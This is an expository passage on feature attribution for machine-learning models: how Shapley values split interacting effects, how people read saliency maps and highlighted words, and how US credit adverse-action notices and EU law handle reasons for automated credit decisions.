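Shares are straightforward when a model adds up separate contributions. In the earlier interest-rate example, applicant A got discounts of 5, 2 and 1 points. A's rate is therefore 8 points lower than that of an applicant with none of the three features, and income accounts for 5 of those points, or 62.5%. Adding the features in a different order doesn't change this share.

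Under the rule x1 AND x2, a model approves an applicant who has both features and rejects one who has neither. If the features are added to the second applicant one at a time, the first changes nothing and the second produces the whole result, whichever order is used. Running the model on all four possible inputs shows that approval needs both features, but not how much of the approval belongs to each. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each feature half. That is a sensible convention for two features with the same role, but no experiment on the model could show that a split of 60 to 40 was wrong. Removing either feature loses the whole result, so in another sense each accounts for 100% of it.

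The shares also depend on the population if the value function is the model's expected output. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of applicants who have x1 and x2, independently. For an applicant with both, the Shapley value of x1 is

φ₁ = ½(1 − p₁)(1 + p₂)

If 10% of applicants have x1 and 90% have x2, the values are 0.855 and 0.055, so x1 gets 94% of the total. If the percentages are swapped, x1 gets 6%, even though the rule and the applicant are the same. Epidemiologists know this problem from studying diseases with several causes. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, note that the strength of one cause depends on how common its complementary causes are.

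A feature's share also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the risk of default is 1%, a large debt doubles it, and losing a job quadruples it, so that both together give 8%. In percentage points, the Shapley value of the debt is 2.5 out of 7, or 36%. On a logarithmic scale, the debt accounts for one doubling out of three, or 33%. Job loss ranks first on both scales because it has the larger separate effect, and when there are only two features, their Shapley values differ by exactly the difference between their separate effects.

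Shares make even less sense when scores have opposite signs. Applicant B's scores are −11/24 for income and 1/24 each for the credit history and the guarantor, which add up to −3/8. Income would account for 122% of the difference, and the other two features for −11% each.

Some philosophers think we do not need to assign degrees to causes. Baron, Beebee and colleagues argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?* that the facts behind such degrees are real, but that people can refer to them directly. For x1 AND x2, this would mean saying that the applicant needed both features, without giving percentages.

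### Giving one score to a group

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure how much goes wrong when every feature must have its own score. For each set of features, they compare the change in output from adding the whole set with the sum of its features' scores, and they add up the errors over all sets. For x1 AND x2, with scores α₁ and α₂, the total error is

|α₁| + |α₂| + |1 − α₁ − α₂|

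This error is never less than 1. Splits of 50 to 50, 60 to 40 and 100 to 0 all give an error of exactly 1, so even this test cannot be used to choose between them. The error falls to 0 if the pair gets a single score of 1 that counts only when both features are present.

You et al. prove a lower limit on the error for sums of two overlapping products, such as x1x2 + x2x3, and that scores for groups can represent any sum of m products without error, using at most m groups. They call the features in a product "correlated", but the theorems require only that the function multiplies them, so the features may be statistically independent.

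They also find that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features, and conclude that single-feature scores cannot model high-dimensional data. But the number of sets grows exponentially too, so the total is a poor guide to the typical error. For their sum of two products with 30 features, giving every feature a score of 0 leaves a total error of 2,048 spread over more than a billion sets.

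The Sum-of-Parts method turns an existing network into a model that scores groups of input features. For each input, one component selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the image patches or words. The original network makes a prediction from each group alone, and another component assigns each prediction a weight. The weighted predictions add up exactly to the new model's output, but the original network may give a different output when it receives the whole input. Each patch or word is either included in a group or left out.

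*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) instead scores groups in an unchanged model. The method puts a group's values into a baseline input and measures how much the output changes. In the phrase "not very bad", it can score "very bad" without the influence of "not". Scores for overlapping groups need not add up to the total change in output. With an all-zero baseline, applicant A's income and credit history together score 1, and so do income and the guarantor, but the output rises by only 1 in total.

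### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Another response is to give the interaction its own number. For two features, a common choice is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, this equals −1/4 both for x1 OR x2 when both features are present and for x1 AND x2 when only x1 is present. Oh separates the two cases by the effect of x2 alone. In the OR case, x2 raises the expected output by 1/4, just as x1 does, so either feature could replace the other and x1 is redundant. In the AND case, the absence of x2 lowers the expected output by 1/4 and makes x1 useless, and Oh calls x1 gated.

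Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, divides the effect of two features into parts. The starting point is the largest change in average output that someone could cause by setting a feature, or both features together. The redundant part is the smaller of the two single-feature effects. A feature's unique part is its own effect minus the redundant part, and the synergistic part is whatever remains of the joint effect. If each feature independently equals 1 with probability p, the parts are:

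| Rule | p | Redundant | Unique to x1 | Unique to x2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| x1 AND x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1 OR x2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| exactly one of x1 and x2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 alone | any | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values calculated from the same effects are 1/2 for each feature in every row except the last, so they do not distinguish the first four rows.

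The definition of redundancy has a weakness, however. In the model ½x1 + ½x2, each feature contributes half its value regardless of the other. But because the two effects are the same size, the method classifies half of the total as redundant, half as synergistic and none as unique. Jansma acknowledges that other definitions of redundancy are possible.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, avoid this result by dividing up the variance in an outcome explained by the features. The interaction part is the extra variance that the best possible model explains compared with the best model that allows no interaction between a feature and the others. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and their values are equally likely. For ½x1 + ½x2, each feature explains half the variance and the interaction part is 0. For x1 AND x2, each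 feature alone explains a third, and the interaction part is the remaining third.

The method also separates interaction from statistical dependence:

leave-one-out importance = variance explained alone + interaction part − dependence part

The contributions of interaction and dependence can cancel. König and colleagues compare two processes with normally distributed features. In the first, the outcome is X1 + X2 and the features are independent. In the second, the outcome is X1 + X2 + √6·X1X2 and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both, each feature alone explains 50% of the variance and the two together explain all of it. Any score based only on these values, including the Shapley value, must therefore be the same for both processes, even though in the second the interaction adds about 26% of the variance and the dependence removes the same amount.

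In the house-price example, longitude and latitude have limited value alone but predict well when combined with the other features. Distance from the ocean is useful alone, but longitude and latitude can replace it.

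## What do readers and the law take graded and yes-or-no explanations to say?

Most people who receive an explanation see only a highlighted image, a shaded sentence or a letter listing a few reasons, and have to work out what it claims without seeing the definition behind it. Researchers have tested how people read the images and sentences, and US law has rules for the letters.

### Masks, contours and heatmaps

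Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested whether people use the extra detail in a graded explanation. They took maps that score each part of a photograph by its importance to an image classifier, and displayed them in three ways:

- A mask shows only the pixels that score above a threshold.
- Contours join points with equal scores, like the height lines on a hiking map.
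- A heatmap colours every pixel by its score.

Ninety participants, 30 for each display, completed 60 trials each. Each trial showed a photograph with an object outlined and nine versions of the same map, which differed in settings such as the mask's threshold. Participants selected every version they thought captured the object well, or none. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly because they expected clear cases to look equally good or bad in any display. Some maps extended far beyond the object, some covered only a little of it, and the rest partly overlapped it.

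Zhao and colleagues measured the fit by dividing the area shared by the object and the high-scoring region by the total area the two covered. When this overlap rose by 0.1, participants accepted about 0.85 more of the nine versions with contours and 0.80 more with heatmaps, but only 0.44 more with masks. The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant. People evidently used the gradations to dismiss dim regions as unimportant, which they could not do with a mask.

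Participants were more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. They accepted an average of 3.6 versions of the oversized maps and 2.4 of the undersized ones. They also preferred higher thresholds for oversized maps, which shrink the visible region, so no single threshold suited every map.

Maps that looked nearly binary, with concentrated areas of high scores and little in between, received more approval than maps with widely spread scores. The simpler explanation for this is the study's design. A nearly binary map looks much the same at every threshold, so someone who accepts one version will probably accept most of the others. Zhao and colleagues explain the result similarly. The result could also mean that people find yes-or-no explanations more convincing.

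The participants judged only whether a map matched an object. A map can match a dog perfectly and still misrepresent what the classifier used. The study therefore shows that people notice gradations, but not that they draw correct conclusions about the model from them.

### Shaded words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked more directly what people think a score means. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from online reviews, with what was supposedly an AI's explanation of how it had judged the sentiment. Each word had a red background, darker for a higher score. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, giving 7,500 ratings.

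The scores were random. Long words were therefore no more likely than short ones to have a dark background, and any effect of word length on the ratings had to come from the readers. The shade had by far the largest effect, but several other things moved the ratings too:

- Ratings rose with a word's length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell again.
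- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, as if people were partly reporting what they would have relied on themselves.
- The same shade got a higher rating when the other words in the sentence were paler.
- Ratings crept up over the course of the 150 sentences.

The workers' comments support some of these readings. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Others treated a very pale background as no colour. One gave a pale surname a 1 and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" it. These workers read a low score as a "no", although the scale had no cutoff between yes and no.

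Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English speakers and real scores from Integrated Gradients. The table shows which effects were statistically significant:

| Influence on the ratings | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| shade | yes | yes | yes |
| word length | yes | yes | yes |
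| sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| order of display | yes | yes | no |
| rank of the shade within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| position, capital letters, grammatical role | no | yes | no |
| how common the word is | no | no | yes |

Only word length distorted the ratings in all three experiments. Bar charts removed that effect, since every word's bar had the same space, but not the effect of rank, so people still judged words against their neighbours. Adjusting the colours to counteract the expected errors removed the drift over time, but word length then distorted the ratings in a different way.

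Yes-or-no highlighting would avoid misread shades, but it is also ambiguous. Schuff and colleagues note that the highlighted words may be a summary that is enough for the decision, or merely evidence that influenced it. The first reading is close to a claim of sufficiency, while the second leaves open how much other evidence there was. Readers can't tell from the highlighting which one to assume.

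### The duty to state principal reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant a statement listing the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get one. Lawyers call this an adverse action notice. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the "principal reason(s)" and does not let the lender say only that the applicant's score was too low.

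The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, explains the requirement in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

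A notice is therefore a yes-or-no explanation without sizes or directions. For applicant B, who lacked only a stable income, the lender could write "income". The commentary does not require that the listed factors guarantee the refusal or that correcting them would lead to approval.

Recent changes have left the duty to give reasons in place. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about reasons for decisions by complex algorithms, one of which had confirmed that the duty applies in full to such decisions. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. It did not change the requirement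 to give reasons or the ban on deliberate discrimination based on a protected characteristic.

### From scores to reasons

A lender that uses a scoring model has to turn an applicant's scores into a list of principal reasons. The commentary accepts several methods and describes two, which compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. In both, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

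This works well when the model just adds up points. For models with interactions, Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed Shapley values in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They calculate these values with an approved applicant as the single reference, and the lender then reports the few features with the largest contributions.

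Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated credit-card data with ten features. They measured risk in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. For one refused applicant, the largest contributions were 1.85 for the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue and 1.71 for the total amount overdue. Credit age, the time since the applicant first borrowed, came third with 1.57. A notice giving only the top two reasons would have listed late payment twice and left out credit age.

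Three of the ten features measured late payment and were strongly correlated. When Nair and colleagues treated them as one feature and grouped the other overlapping features too, late payment contributed 4.48 and credit age came second with 1.79. Grouping changed one of the top two reasons for refusing this applicant, although the model was the same. For their other refused applicant, the top two reasons were credit age and credit inquiries with or without grouping.

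Grouping also prevents impossible comparisons. The percentage of a credit-card limit in use is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of these three values describes a record that nobody could have. But a large contribution from this group doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The lender still has to word the notice accurately.

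### Who the applicant is compared with

The choice of reference applicants can matter more to an explanation than errors in the model. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records with known risks, trained boosted trees on them and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed, and averaged the Shapley values. They chose the 50 either at random or by taking those whom the model's trees most often grouped with the refused applicant.

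Switching from one version to the other changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risks while keeping the same references changed it for about 7%, and using a different software library to train the trees changed it for 3 to 6%. Retraining had a much larger effect in the previous section's simulation with correlated kinds of income, so these low figures may not hold for every model.

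One refused applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit-card limit of about $31,000. The contributions, in log odds, were:

| Group of features | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| credit-card use | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| everything else | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| total difference | 1.76 | 1.75 |

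The random references used 53% of their limits on average, the same as the applicant, but only about half had a late payment, so late payment explained most of the difference. The similar references all had late payments, like the applicant, but used only 27% of their limits, so credit-card use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. Both columns correctly account for the difference in scores, and both features pointed to higher risk. Given the rest of the record, learning about the late payments multiplied the true odds of default by about 7.5, and learning about the credit-card use by about 2.9.

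The third row shows how a notice can mislead when it omits the direction of a feature's effect. With random references, the age of the credit file makes the second-largest contribution. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, compared with an average of under 7 years for the references. Someone who read "length of credit history" in the notice would probably think that the history was too short, when its length had raised the predicted risk. This happened because the simulation was designed to make newer files less risky for people who use much of their credit. Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should not contain such reversals, and recommend forcing the predicted risk to fall as credit age rises.

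### Which test suits a notice

The regulation requires accurate reasons, and researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's behaviour for a given input. They have many tests of faithfulness, which often disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine eight of them and argue that each tests a different claim. They sort the tests into three families:

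| Family | Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| correspondence | the scores predict or track changes in the output | change some features and compare the output with the scores |
| dependence | the output depends on the named features | remove or change the named features |
| retained support and invariance | the named features are enough | keep only the named features, or change the others |

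Suppose a model uses savings, income and a guarantor to give an applicant a 90% chance of approval. Savings give 60% alone or with one of the other features. Income and the guarantor give 90% together but only 20% each alone. If an explanation may name only one feature, a test that keeps only that feature ranks savings first, because 60% is closer to 90% than 20% is. A test that removes the named feature ranks income above savings, because the chance falls to 60% without income but stays at 90% without savings. Both results are correct, because "savings mattered" can mean either that savings alone bring the chance close to 90% or that the chance falls without them.

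Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness in general does not determine which test to use. Choosing a test requires deciding what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine their results. These decisions depend on the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that govern it. The main purposes of adverse action notices are to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds and to help applicants improve their records or correct errors.

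They apply this view to the Wells Fargo method. Choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values is equivalent to maximising a test from the correspondence family, in which replacing more of the named factors should go with a larger fall in the risk score. Under this method, the principal reasons are thus the factors with the largest shares of the difference. The regulation does not say that a principal reason is a share, and the notice reports no shares.

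Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it and should show the applicant what fell short. The reference in Nair and colleagues' example was far from the threshold, with a predicted default risk of 1.6% when the lender would have accepted up to 25%. The commentary also allows comparisons with all applicants, so Shanklin and colleagues' argument is about what serves applicants best and not a legal requirement. Choosing a reference close to the threshold also leaves much undecided, because both sets of references in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation were close to it.

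Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend a test for features that interact. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| short credit history | 2 | 4 |
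| high credit use | 2 | 4 |
| late payments | 3 | 3 |
| credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons based on Shapley values would list late payments and inquiries. If the reported credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than fixing either listed factor. If the applicant is 3.5 above the lender's limit, correcting the credit use alone would be enough for approval. Without that correction, both listed factors would have to improve.

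Ranking the factors by the last column would not always work either. If either of two problems is enough for a penalty, both would score 0, as applicant A's credit history and guarantor did on Främling's measure. The notice might then mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask lenders who rank by Shapley values to justify dividing joint effects this way and to explain how the resulting list helps applicants.

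### European law

European law requires more than a list of factors. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people who are subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that explaining the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result could be.

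The EU's AI Act gives a further right to people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements", a phrase that resembles "principal reasons". Neither European law requires Shapley values or a set number of reasons. But the court's suggestion concerns what would have changed the result, which is close to what a contrastive set identifies. A lender following it would tell applicant B that a stable income would have led to approval, whereas a US lender may write only "income".
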